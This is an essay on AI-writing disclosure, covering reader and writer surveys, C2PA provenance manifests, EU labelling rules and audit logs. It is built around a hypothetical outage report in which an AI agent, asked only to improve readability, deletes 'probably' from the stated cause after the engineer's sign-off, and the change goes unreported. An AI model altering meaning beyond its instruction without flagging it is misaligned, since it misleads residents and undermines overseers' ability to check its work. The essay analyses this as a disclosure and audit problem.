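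Participants judged only imagined work at one company, and wording such as "you're writing" may have encouraged them to favour themselves. That could explain why even a colleague who wrote an equal share scored slightly below zero. It is less likely to explain the difference between partners, because both groups read the same wording.

Participants gave more credit for changing content than for changing form, but they thought checking facts deserved only an acknowledgement, whether a human or an AI did it. People may therefore undervalue the engineer's correction too, though the survey didn't cover a correction as important as one to the stated cause of an outage.

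### Authors with something to disclose

If a publisher disclosed AI's part only in proportion to the credit it deserved, the disclosure would reflect this discount, and residents might learn less about an agent's work than about a colleague's identical work. Authorship is also a poor guide because people don't claim it consistently. He and colleagues report that *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found people were less likely to declare an AI system's involvement than another person's, even though they didn't think they had authored the AI's text.

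Being an author also doesn't remove the need to disclose. The Copyright Office accepted that Allen had added his own creative work but still asked him to disclaim the rest. Likewise, the engineer can be the author of several passages in the outage report, but the utility still has to disclose the agent's paragraphs when it applies to register the report.

Conversely, a tiny AI edit can change a report's claim without giving the utility anything to disclaim under the copyright rule. This would be the case if the engineer had written the whole report and the agent had only deleted "probably" from the claim about the cause.

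An agent can even shape a report without editing it. Suppose it suggests that the engineer focus on the valve and leave out a faulty pump, and the engineer then writes every word. The Copyright Office says that using AI to brainstorm or outline shouldn't affect copyright if the person doesn't incorporate the output. That makes sense for deciding who owns the wording, but the agent would still have helped choose the explanation residents read. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) criticises methods that trace only edits for missing this kind of influence on a writer's goals. To disclose it, the utility would have to keep the engineer's conversation with the agent, since the suggestion wouldn't appear in any saved version of the report.

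## What readers and writers think should be disclosed

Another possible rule is to disclose whatever the audience would want to know. It could cover an agent that steered the engineer towards the valve without writing any of the report, if residents cared about that. But a publisher that adopts this rule has to find out what its audience wants, and readers may disagree with writers or with one another.

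### A survey about imagined texts

In August 2025, Fang and colleagues asked 727 adults in the United States whether disclosing the use of AI was necessary. Each person read one vignette, a short description of an imagined situation, then answered yes or no and could explain their choice. Some imagined reading the text and others imagined writing it. The text was a personal statement for a school application, a cover letter, a software tutorial, an article on American history, a science fiction story or a travel blog post. Every vignette stated that no rule explicitly forbade AI.

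The vignettes also described how the writer had used AI, varying four factors that Fang and colleagues drew mainly from Khosrowi and colleagues' account of credit.

Replaceability is the extent to which the writer could have produced a similar text without AI. It is high for a travel blogger who could have written much the same post with a dictionary and a search engine. Effort is the time and work the writer put in. A job applicant who spends an evening refining prompts for a cover letter puts in more effort than one who sends the first result.

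Intentionality is the extent to which the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI system towards it. A novelist who knows the plot and asks for scenes that fit it shows more intentionality than one who lets the system decide where the story goes. Directness is how much of the AI output went into the final text with few or no changes. Pasting whole AI paragraphs into a history article is more direct than only consulting them as a reference.

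Each factor could be high or low, which gives 16 combinations. Fang and colleagues used eight of them, enough to estimate the effect of each factor as long as the factors don't interact in complicated ways.

### Where readers and writers disagree

Writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower than readers' odds. Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no. If 80% of readers wanted disclosure in some situation (odds of 4 to 1), about 45% of writers would want it (odds of about 0.8 to 1).

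That figure applies only when all four factors are low. The statistical model let the gap vary with each factor, and its coefficients give the following multipliers. A multiplier above 1 means people were more likely to call disclosure necessary when the factor was high.

| Factor, high compared with low | Effect on readers' odds | Effect on writers' odds |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | × 0.47 | × 0.73 |
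| Effort | × 0.95 | × 0.79 |
| Intentionality | × 0.29 | × 1.36 |
| Directness | × 2.56 | × 2.27 |

Readers cared most about disclosure when the writer had let AI take the lead, had pasted in much of its output or could not have managed without it. The writer's effort made no detectable difference, although Fang and colleagues had expected people to demand more disclosure from writers who did little work. One possible reason is that readers can't tell from a writer's effort where the content came from, since the writer may have spent that effort on prompts. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. High effort could have lowered readers' odds of wanting disclosure by as much as 45% or raised them by as much as 62%.

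Intentionality was the only factor on which readers and writers clearly differed. When the writer let AI take the lead instead of following a clear plan, readers were more likely to call disclosure necessary and writers were slightly less likely to. The difference between the two groups is well supported, but the writers' shift is small. Fang and colleagues report no separate test of it, and judging by the standard errors, it could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a clear plan reassures readers and makes little difference to writers. The gap is widest when AI takes the lead and almost disappears when the plan is clear and the other three factors are low, with writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary only about 5% below readers'.

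An appendix to the paper swaps the wording for high and low replaceability. This is probably a misprint, because the main text is consistent, but if the researchers coded the answers that way, the replaceability effect would be reversed.

The purpose of the text, whether to evaluate the writer, teach or entertain, had no detectable effect either. This is surprising, because 129 participants mentioned the purpose when explaining their answers. But each of them saw only one text, so nobody had to decide whether a tutorial needs disclosure more than a science fiction story does.

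Participants' values mattered more than any of the four factors. Each extra point on a five-point scale of how much they valued honesty about AI use multiplied their odds of calling disclosure necessary by about 8.5. This result is partly circular, since people who have just called disclosure necessary are likely to agree that honesty about AI is valuable. Still, it suggests that a publisher won't find one answer that satisfies all its readers.

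### What researchers expect and what they disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi, who found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 computer science conferences, also compared researchers' expectations with practice. They asked 109 researchers to rate 21 research tasks from 1 (AI use need not be disclosed) to 5 (disclosure is always needed). The researchers rated each task three times: with no mention of human involvement, with an author who did most of the work and checked AI output closely, and with an author who left most of the work to AI and checked it loosely.

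The average rating was 2.95, close to "sometimes needed", but answers varied widely. Low human involvement raised the ratings by 0.49 on average, and high involvement lowered them by 0.44. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored just under 2.5. Translating a paper scored 3.31, perhaps because translation can introduce errors that are hard to spot.

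Mohapatra and Pruthi then used a language model to find and classify 13,867 disclosure statements in papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, two conferences on AI and language technology. They found a statement in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers, although the ICLR figure includes statements that the authors had not used AI.

| Content of the statement | What researchers thought | ICLR statements | EMNLP statements |
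|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or polishing the text | Rarely needed | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Writing or editing code | Sometimes needed | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Translating the paper | Sometimes needed | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Generating synthetic data | Usually needed | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Taking responsibility for AI-assisted work | Expected by 71% | 23% | 2% |

The mismatch over polishing is less worrying than it looks, because authors probably polish text with AI far more often than they generate data with it, and an unnecessary disclosure does little harm. The figures also don't show how many authors generated data without disclosing it. The missing declarations of responsibility are harder to excuse, because a large majority expected them. Some authors may have thought them redundant, since the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose policy EMNLP follows, already makes authors responsible for everything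 they submit (ACL, 2024).

Even a complete disclosure statement may be uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions by different authors. It lists what AI was and wasn't used for and says that the authors take responsibility, so it contains everything respondents expected. But it can hardly describe what all 95 teams did, and a detector flagged it as AI-generated.

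The survey is a limited guide to what readers want, because 70 of the 109 respondents had no more than three years of research experience and all of them worked in a field where people know AI tools unusually well. Mohapatra and Pruthi nevertheless suggest that conferences use such ratings to decide which tasks authors must disclose, and make disclosure of polishing optional. ACL similarly distinguishes polishing an author's own text from creating new content, which authors must disclose. The academic publisher John Benjamins, by contrast, asks authors in its *AI policy* to declare AI editing, and warns that AI may introduce errors or change the meaning, as the agent did when it deleted "probably".

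### Why writers don't disclose

Most journals now ask authors to disclose AI use, but few authors do. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, nearly always one that required disclosure. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly those journals' share of the total, so the policies seem to have made little difference.

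The rate at ICLR was much higher, perhaps partly because authors submitted those papers later. ICLR also encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, whereas He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments.

He and Bu list fear as only one possible reason writers don't disclose AI use, alongside unfamiliar rules and unsettled norms. It is nevertheless the usual explanation, and appears in the Times Higher Education headline *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use*. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) offers better evidence, drawn from people's own accounts of AI use they had wanted to hide. In the 77 cases that concerned the use of AI itself, the most common reason was the person's own moral doubt (34%). One participant felt like a cheat for using ChatGPT to write. Fear that others would judge their personality or attitudes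 came next (20%).

Those researchers had asked specifically about secrets, so they were likely to hear about shame. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, asked freelancers about their work more generally and heard a different explanation. Of the 41 they interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only when a client asked, which was the most common practice. Most thought AI was so ordinary that mentioning it would be awkward, like telling a boss which software they used for email, and were not afraid of the client's reaction. In surveys of 100 freelancers and 145 clients, 8.6% of the freelancers said they would disclose AI use without being asked, while 25.9% of the clients expected them to.

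In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), people who were cautiously open to disclosure generally wanted to describe how they had used AI. They feared that a label alone would make others think they had done none of the work.

The design of a form can make a large difference to whether people disclose AI use. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* reports two experiments from about 2022. In the first, 30 people published postcards on a website, and when the language model GPT-3 had written the whole postcard, only 7 (23%) mentioned AI in the blank author field. In the second, 96 people chose authors from a list that included AI, and 71 (74%) named it. When they believed that a person had written the postcard for them, 79 named the ghostwriter. Different people took part in the two experiments, but the results suggest that many who leave AI out will include it if asked.

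Asking directly should therefore work well for people who see AI as too ordinary to mention, but it may be less effective with those who feel ashamed or fear punishment. Hwang and colleagues found that when clients banned AI, freelancers often saw a reason to stay silent, because disclosure would only confirm that they had broken the rule. Where AI use is normal and permitted, people seem more relaxed about disclosing it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), 97.8% of the professionals surveyed used AI to generate code, and participants felt confident telling managers and colleagues about it.

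### Problems with relying on expectations

These findings make the rule harder to apply, because a text can have several audiences. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers considered drafting emails with AI a minor use, while clients saw it as a major one if the messages went to customers. Even people in the same line of work disagree. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), some development professionals called AI a routine aid that needs no acknowledgement, while others treated disclosure as a matter of integrity.

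Expectations also change with custom, sometimes in opposite directions. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) write in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that they used to favour mandatory disclosure. They changed their minds partly because they now think AI's help with writing deserves too little credit to need recognition. The publisher Springer Nature seems to have moved towards disclosure. Its older *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* said authors need not declare AI copy editing for readability, grammar or formatting, but its newer *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says they should.

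A defender of the rule can accept that disclosure may become unnecessary in some cases, since a notice that AI polished a text tells readers nothing if they already assume it. But writers can bring this about themselves. If they stop disclosing AI use, readers may come to expect undisclosed use, and the rule would then no longer require disclosure. One participant in Fang and colleagues' survey already reasoned similarly, calling disclosure unnecessary because AI use is "a common practice".

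People may also want to know things that wouldn't help them. Some residents might like to know whether the engineer's first language is English, but the utility shouldn't tell them, because it has no bearing on what happened to the valve. Hosseini and colleagues worry that disclosing help with writing could increase bias against non-native speakers. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help from reviewers until they have judged the paper.

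Conversely, people may not ask for information that would help them. For example, residents may not think to ask whether a person checked the text after the AI system's last change, a detail missing from all the vignettes.

When readers and writers disagree about disclosure, the writer's feeling that there is nothing to tell should count for less, because the writer already knows what the AI system did and disclosure exists for people who can't see the process. Writers may also overestimate what others can see. In Hwang and colleagues' study, 63.5% of freelancers believed that clients could usually recognise AI use from the work alone, but clients rated their own ability to do so at 3.11 out of 5.

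This is a good reason to put readers' wishes ahead of writers', even though disclosure may make readers trust writers less. It doesn't show that publishers should grant every wish. A more defensible rule would require publishers to disclose what readers can't see and could reasonably use to judge the text. They would have to disclose an unchecked change to the stated cause of the outage, but not the engineer's first language. Surveys would then be useful evidence of what readers need, but publishers would still have to judge whether the information helps.

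### What residents and the engineer would want

In the outage report, replaceability is high because the engineer could have written it without AI. Directness is also high because the agent was the last to type 800 of the 949 words. Intentionality is fairly low because the engineer gave the report direction only after the agent had drafted it. Effort is harder to rate because the engineer worked on the text but nobody worked on the last pass, though effort matters little in these results.

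Fang and colleagues' figures predict that many residents would want disclosure. Residents' odds of wanting it would be about nine times higher for the actual report than if the engineer had planned the report and used the agent's text only as a reference. For people in the engineer's position, the odds would be only 1.7 times higher. If effort is counted as low and 80% of residents wanted disclosure of the actual report, only about 53% of writers would want it too. These predictions are rough because they assume that the factors simply multiply and that people judge a utility's report much as they judge a cover letter or a blog post.

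But the engineer is also a reader here, because they never saw the result of the readability edit and know as little about that step as the residents do. An engineer who sees no need to tell the public about the agent's first draft may still want to be told immediately that the agent changed the stated cause after the sign-off.

Mohapatra and Pruthi's task ratings would put the emphasis on the wrong step. Under these ratings, disclosure is "recommended" for drafting parts of a text but optional for editing for readability, and the readability edit removed "probably". Because no human checked that edit, its rating would rise to just under 3, or "sometimes needed". The respondents' views on what a disclosure statement should include are more useful in this case, since 62% wanted to know how far humans had overseen the AI's work.

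Mohapatra and Pruthi offer a template in which authors say that they have reviewed all AI-assisted work and take responsibility for it. The utility couldn't truthfully use this template for version 3. It could say that an AI agent drafted the report and later reworded it, and that an engineer approved an earlier version but has not checked the final wording. If it had to publish that, it would probably ask the engineer to read the report again.

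## Content Credentials: a signed record of each edit

The tests so far give different results for the outage report partly because they depend on different steps in its history. Amazon's rule for books depends on who wrote the first draft, while the EU's rule on labels depends on whether anyone reviewed the text after the last AI change. A publisher could avoid choosing a test by recording who changed the report and in what order, and letting each reader decide whether to call it AI-assisted.

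The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, maintains Content Credentials, a standard for such records. The standard is best known for photographs and video, but in February C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3 had extended it to plain text documents. In July, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gave worked examples of recording AI edits under version 2.4.

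Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, software that checks a record should establish whether the record belongs to its file, has the correct form and is free from tampering. The software should not rate the history as good or bad, because the standard deliberately leaves judgments about content to others.

### How the record works

A Content Credential contains small statements called assertions. One assertion might list the edits to a file, and another might identify the AI model that made them. The software that creates the record refers to these assertions in a claim and signs the claim digitally. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. If the file started from an earlier one, the earlier file is called an ingredient, and the new file normally includes the earlier file's manifest.

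Hashes link these parts. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and changing even one character produces a different code. When the agent saves version 3 of the outage report, the software does roughly the following.

1. It computes a hash of the report and stores it in an assertion.
2. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists these in the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer holds.

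If someone put "probably" back into the published file without making a new manifest, the file would no longer match the hash from the first step. Checking software would report that the file had changed, but not which word. If someone rewrote an assertion to hide an AI edit, the assertion would no longer match the claim, and rewriting the claim would invalidate the signature.

A record with a valid signature can still contain false assertions. C2PA (2025) explains that Content Credentials don't verify the truth of a file's history, which may also be incomplete because people can change a file without updating its record. Someone can remove the whole record and leave a file that looks as if it never had one, so a missing record is no evidence that a person wrote the text.

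Every standard manifest must start with one of two actions. "Created" means the file is new, and "opened" means the software started from an existing file. An action can have a source type, which describes where the content came from. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, defines most source types.

### Three manifests for the outage report

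The agent's first draft is a new file, so its manifest starts with "created" and a source type for AI-generated content. When the engineer edits the draft, the software opens version 1 as an ingredient and records a human edit. For the readability edit, the software opens version 2 and records an AI edit. The table gives the source types with slightly shortened definitions from IPTC's *Digital Source Type*.

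| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | Created | Opened version 1 | Opened version 2 |
| Next action | – | Edited | Edited |
| Source type | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | humanEdits | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia |
| Meaning | Created by an AI model trained on captured content | Changed by people using non-generative tools | Changed using a generative AI model |

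The published file would normally contain all three manifests, which would show that the agent, the engineer and then the agent again worked on the text. Such a record could also distinguish the two identical reports with opposite histories. The engineer's report would start with the source type "digitalCreation", for media that a person made with non-generative tools, and end with an AI edit, while the agent's report would start with AI-generated content and end with a human edit.

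A shortened manifest for version 3 could look like this, without the web addresses and most of the hashes.

```json
{
  "label": "version-3",
  "claim.v2": {
    "claim_generator_info": {"name": "Report Agent"},
    "created_assertions": ["ingredient", "actions",
                           "ai-disclosure", "hash"]
  },
  "assertions": {
    "ingredient": {
      "relationship": "parentOf",
      "activeManifest": "version-2"
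    },
    "actions": {
      "allActionsIncluded": true,
      "actions": [
        {"action": "c2pa.opened", "ingredients": ["version-2"]},
        {"action": "c2pa.edited",
         "when": "2026-11-12T16:40:00Z",
         "softwareAgent": "Report Agent",
         "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia",
         "changes": ["Section 1, paragraphs 1 to 12"],
         "relatedAssertions": ["ai-disclosure"]}
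      ]
    },
    "ai-disclosure": {
      "modelType": "transformer",
      "humanOversightLevel": "prompt_guided"
    },
    "hash": {"alg": "sha256", "hash": "9f2c..."}
  },
  "signature": {"algorithm": "ES256", "signer": "Agent's vendor"}
}
```

| Field | What it means for version 3 |
|---|---|
| claim_generator_info | The software that made the record |
| created_assertions | The assertions for which the signer takes responsibility |
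| parentOf, activeManifest | Version 3 started from version 2, and this is the link to version 2's record |
| allActionsIncluded | The software declares that it has listed every action |
| when | The time of the edit, according to the software |
| softwareAgent | The program that made the edit |
| changes | The regions of the report that the edit affected |
| ai-disclosure | Details of the AI model and of human oversight |
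| hash | The code that ties the manifest to the exact file |
| signature | The signer's proof that nobody has altered the claim |

If the "allActionsIncluded" field is missing, checking software should treat the list of edits as possibly incomplete. The utility should therefore be wary of a tool that leaves out the field, because its record could omit an AI edit and still be valid.

### Oversight and sign-off

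The AI-disclosure assertion is the closest thing in the standard to a statement about human review. A schema that Google (2026) published to match version 2.4 lists three values for the level of human oversight: "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated". Only the model type is required, so a tool can leave out the oversight level.

"Prompt_guided" seems to describe what a person did before the AI system produced the text, and "human_validated" what someone did afterwards, so the three values don't form a simple scale. If the engineer had approved version 1 unchanged, both descriptions would have been true of it, but the field holds only one value. Google's schema doesn't define validation, so a tool could record "human_validated" after an engineer checked every fact or after a press officer skimmed the report. Only the engineer's check would count as human review under the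 EU's guidelines.

"Prompt_guided" suits version 3, because someone asked the agent to improve readability and nobody checked the result. The engineer's approval of version 2 is harder to record. The AI-disclosure assertion must be attached to an action or an ingredient, and the only action that changed the text in version 2 was the engineer's own edit. The standard's list of actions includes "published" but not approval. The utility could define its own action for approval, but other organisations' software might not recognise it.

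The core record doesn't identify the engineer either. After removing references to human identity from the standard, C2PA described its focus as "The How not the Who" in a presentation (C2PA, 2024). The vendor of the software that makes a manifest also signs it (Creator Assertions Working Group, *Identity Assertion*, 2024). A valid signature on version 2 might therefore mean only that the maker of a word processor vouches for the list of edits.

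The working group's identity assertion is meant to fill this gap. It lets a person prove control of a digital identity and document their role in making the file, so the engineer could be named in the record as the person who approved version 2. A typed note such as "facts checked" would be weaker evidence. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, advises treating assertions based on human input as "gathered", meaning the software passes them on but the signer doesn't take responsibility for them.

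### What the signing tool decides

Readers can classify a text for themselves only if tools describe edits consistently, but the standard gives tools a lot of freedom. The white paper's examples use two source types for AI edits to existing content. The source type is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in an example where an AI system enhances an existing file, and "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" in examples where an AI system removes a tree from a photograph or writes three paragraphs of a PDF.

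The first choice conflicts with the white paper's rule that "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" is for content that a model made entirely, without existing media as a primary input, which can't be true of an enhancement. The source type also doesn't seem to describe only what the AI system added, because then the three AI-written paragraphs should have the same type, and they don't. The difference matters because IPTC names the two types "Created using Generative AI" and "Edited using Generative AI". A website that displayed these names could describe the same readability edit in either way.

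The tool also has to name the action. C2PA uses "edited" for editorial changes, which alter the content's meaning or intent, and "enhanced" for changes that don't, such as noise reduction. This resembles the EU's distinction between substantial changes and standard editing, but the specification has no test for deciding which label applies. The last pass over the outage report should count as "edited" because deleting "probably" changed the meaning. An agent asked only to improve readability could easily miss that change and record the pass as "enhanced".

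Edits recorded as human have a similar problem. If the engineer had copied 250 words from a separate chatbot into a word processor, the program could have detected that someone had pasted text, but not where the text came from. It would probably have recorded the words as "humanEdits", and the signature would still be valid.

### How much changed, and where

None of these terms indicates the size of an edit. In September 2024, IPTC retired its source type for minor human edits, such as retouching a magazine photograph, and replaced it with "humanEdits", which covers changes of any size. The record would now show the same source type whether an engineer moved one comma in an agent's draft or rewrote half of it.

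The record can also specify which regions of a file an edit changed. These can be rectangles or polygons in an image, or ranges of paragraphs in a tagged PDF, which stores its own structure. The white paper recommends recording regions when AI has changed only part of a file, but notes that some tools can't do this. A record without them is still valid.

Even a complete list of the changed regions would be of little use for version 3. The agent replaced 42% of the words, so it probably changed something in every paragraph, and the marked region would be the whole report. The marking would not single out the paragraph about the valve. Because the word "probably" is missing from version 3, a tool could at most mark the paragraph that used to contain it.

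To see what the agent deleted, a reader would need the text of version 2. The record normally includes only a hash of that version, and nobody can recover the text from a hash. This matters less with photographs, because the specification recommends storing a thumbnail of each ingredient, which lets people compare the two pictures. A thumbnail of a 950-word report would be unreadable. The white paper shows how to embed a text prompt in a manifest, and the utility could probably embed version 2 in much the same way.

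### The order of edits

The specification doesn't guarantee that a manifest lists actions in the order they happened, except that "created" or "opened" comes first. Each action can include a time, but this is optional and no independent party has verified it. If the engineer and the agent took turns in one editing program and saved the file only at the end, the manifest could list a human edit and an AI edit without reliably showing which came last.

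This would be a serious gap under the EU's labelling rule. The utility can avoid it by saving a separate manifest at each sign-off. The links between manifests would then show that version 3 came after version 2, whatever order the actions appear in. A trusted timestamp from an independent authority on each signature would also show when the software signed each manifest.

The record can also omit repeated edits. A tool that performs the same action many times may record it once, with a field that shows whether it happened more than once. Ten rounds of light polishing would appear as ten AI edits if the tool saved a manifest after each round, but perhaps as only one if it saved after all ten.

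### Applying the tests to the record

Readers who want to classify the outage report for themselves could apply some of the earlier tests with this record but not others.

| Test | What a reader needs to know | Whether the record for version 3 shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first draft | Source type in the first manifest | Yes, an AI system |
| Who changed the text last | Order of the manifests | Yes, an AI system |
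| AI's share of the words | Words added or replaced at each step | No, only the marked paragraphs |
| Effect on the meaning | Wording before and after each edit | Only if the utility embeds version 2 |
| Human review of the final version | Who approved which version, and what they checked | Partly, if someone adds an identity assertion |
| Human authorship | What the engineer wrote or arranged | Only that the engineer edited the draft |

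The record is best at showing the order of edits and much weaker at showing their size and effect. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) promises audiences "a precise account of when and how AI was involved". That description is fair only when the editing tools fill in the record's optional fields.

Few residents would open a manifest. Most would see only the summary a website or app made from it, so the developers of that software would in practice decide how to classify the report. Meta faced the same kind of decision with its "Made with AI" label. Better records would have helped it distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented one, but it would still have had to decide which needed a label.

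A shared record is still better than a label alone because other people can use it to check the classification. A journalist who disagreed with a website's summary of the outage report could look at the three manifests and point out that an agent had edited the report last.

### How records get lost

Records are easy to lose, especially with text. For example, when a resident copies the sentence about the valve from a PDF into an email, the manifest isn't copied because it belongs to the PDF file.

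Plain text has no separate place for metadata, so the standard stores the manifest as invisible characters within the text, normally at the end. Copying the whole report may preserve the manifest if the software keeps those characters, but copying one paragraph from the middle will not. Even a complete copy would fail the check if someone typed a greeting above it, because the text would no longer match its hash.

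Social media platforms often remove metadata from uploaded files, and they don't always show users the metadata they receive. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. A report on the utility's own website wouldn't have this problem, but a screenshot of it on social media would have no record.

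Publishing software is another weak point. In November 2026, Drupal, which many organisations use to run their websites, supported Content Credentials only in an early test version. According to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026), checking software can report the wrong result for a signed file if it misses a problem. The Alpha 2 update fixed several such faults, but important limitations remained.

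The record can also break before publication. Suppose the engineer edits version 1 in a word processor that doesn't support Content Credentials. The program may discard the agent's manifest, or keep it even though it no longer matches the text. When the agent opens the result, version 2, the file has no valid record of the engineer's work. The agent can still sign a manifest for the readability edit, but that manifest will list version 2 as an ingredient of unknown origin unless the agent's software describes the source in some other way.

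The engineer's edits may be the step most likely to go missing, because the EU requires providers of AI systems to mark their output but doesn't require ordinary word processors to record human edits. The remaining record could then make the report look more like the agent's work than it was. That wouldn't help residents, who may want to know that an engineer had corrected the draft.

C2PA has a partial remedy for lost records. A publisher can keep a copy of the manifest in a database, where software can find it using a watermark or a fingerprint (a set of features computed from the content). This should work better for a photograph than for a copied sentence, since a short sentence has few distinctive features and may appear in many texts.

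The standard has still attracted wide interest. C2PA counted more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates in July 2026, though these figures don't measure how many files have a record or how many readers check one. Public bodies are starting to try the standard too. In October, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* described a British government trial as a way to help people recognise trusted government content.

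In the white paper *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which summarises a technical study of the C2PA specifications, Golaszewski (2026) calls the standard promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. A public report on the cause of an outage is close to these uses, particularly if residents or the valve's manufacturer might go to court. The utility could still publish a record as useful information, but it shouldn't treat it as its only proof of who changed what.

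### How much history to publish

Recording more, including prompts, earlier versions and the names of the people who approved them, could help address these gaps, but point 73 of the European Commission's guidelines doesn't require a full provenance chain.

Publishing everything could expose personal or security-sensitive information. The engineer's prompts might mention a resident who complained or a colleague who had failed to inspect the valve. The white paper warns that prompts can contain personal data and advises tool makers to obtain consent before embedding them. Version 2 could also contain a passage the utility removed for security reasons, such as one giving the location of a vulnerable pumping station, and embedding the full text would publish that passage.

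A detailed history also exposes the people who do the work. Timestamps could show that the engineer approved the report at midnight or spent only four minutes on it. That might be useful evidence of a hurried review, but it could embarrass someone who had read the draft carefully the day before. Engineers who expect the public to examine every deleted sentence may avoid writing down early doubts about the cause, which could make the final report worse.

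World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that companies' software could override the privacy protections in the C2PA specifications, which let people remove some sensitive metadata and call for tools to make including it optional. It also notes that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. These risks are small for a utility's engineer but greater for an anonymous activist whose editing software adds a name to a file.

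The standard lets publishers redact assertions from earlier manifests if the new claim declares the redaction. This is better than silent removal because readers can see that something is missing. The listed reasons for redaction include personal data, trade secrets and confidential government information. But the publisher decides what to redact, and a utility company that wanted to hide an embarrassing prompt could call it confidential.

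Recording more is most justified for changes that nobody has approved. Without the wording of version 2, no one outside the utility can tell that the agent changed a probable cause to a definite one. Residents have a much stronger claim to know about that change than about the engineer's working hours, and the utility could disclose it in one sentence without publishing any prompts.

Hashes also let the utility publish less than it records. The public file could contain the order of the edits, the source types and a hash of each version, while the utility kept the texts and prompts private. If someone later disputed the cause of the outage, the utility could give version 2 to an investigator, who could compute its hash and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the utility hadn't rewritten version 2 after the dispute began.

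## What an auditor needs to know about agent work

An investigator asking how "probably" disappeared from the outage report needs far more detail than a resident who wants to know whether AI helped write it. A public label has to be short and describes only the published text, while an internal audit record can be long and private and also covers the steps that led to the text. A utility could comply with all the EU's rules on marks and labels and still be unable to reconstruct what its agent did.

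### Agent work that needs no mark

Article 50(2) is meant for content that people will perceive, so the European Commission's guidelines exclude much of what an agent produces while it works. Under point 63, an agent's reasoning and its browser actions need no mark. Point 68 excludes source code, including comments that are an integral part of it, and messages between agents that no person sees. Point 87 exempts strictly technical output within a company, such as maintenance instructions, if only a limited group of professionals will use it and safeguards prevent misuse outside the company.

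Suppose that before drafting the outage report, the agent wrote a program to count the affected homes, asked another agent to check the pressure readings, and prepared a technical note on the valve for the utility's engineers. Probably none of this work would need a mark. If a bug made the program count 4,000 homes instead of 6,000, the wrong number would appear in a correctly marked report, and the mark would not reveal the error.

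These exclusions make sense because a message can't deceive people who never see it, but they mean that marks can't also serve as an audit trail. An auditor also needs the engineer's name, which marks can't provide. Under point 94, marking concerns how content came about, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects the engineer's privacy.

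### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act covers record-keeping separately, in its rules for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

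These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts.

An agent that opened and closed the utility's valves could well be high-risk, because Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water. One that only writes reports about the valves would not be, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to log its edits. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 describes the events to log only in general terms, except for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), where the logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. Keeping logs for six months may also not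 be enough if the valve's manufacturer sues a year after the outage. The utility therefore has to decide for itself what to record.

### The audit questions

For each change to a text or program, an auditor should be able to find out who or what made it, when, on what instruction, and which version it started from, as well as who approved which exact version. A complete record of the agent's last pass over the outage report might contain the following.

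| Question | Entry for version 3 |
|---|---|
| Who or what made the change? | The agent, with the exact version of its model |
| Who asked for it, and in what words? | A named employee, who typed "improve readability" |
| Which version did the agent start from? | Version 2, with a stored copy |
| When did it make the change? | 12 November 2026, 16:40 |
| What changed? | 400 words replaced and "probably" deleted |
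| Who approved which version? | The engineer approved version 2; nobody approved version 3 |

An auditor can't answer any of these questions from the label "AI-assisted", which would be just as true if the engineer had told the agent to remove "probably" and then approved the result. The auditor can see the deletion immediately by comparing versions 2 and 3. A standard comparison program puts a minus sign before the old line and a plus sign before the new one.

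```diff
- The outage was probably caused by a failed valve.
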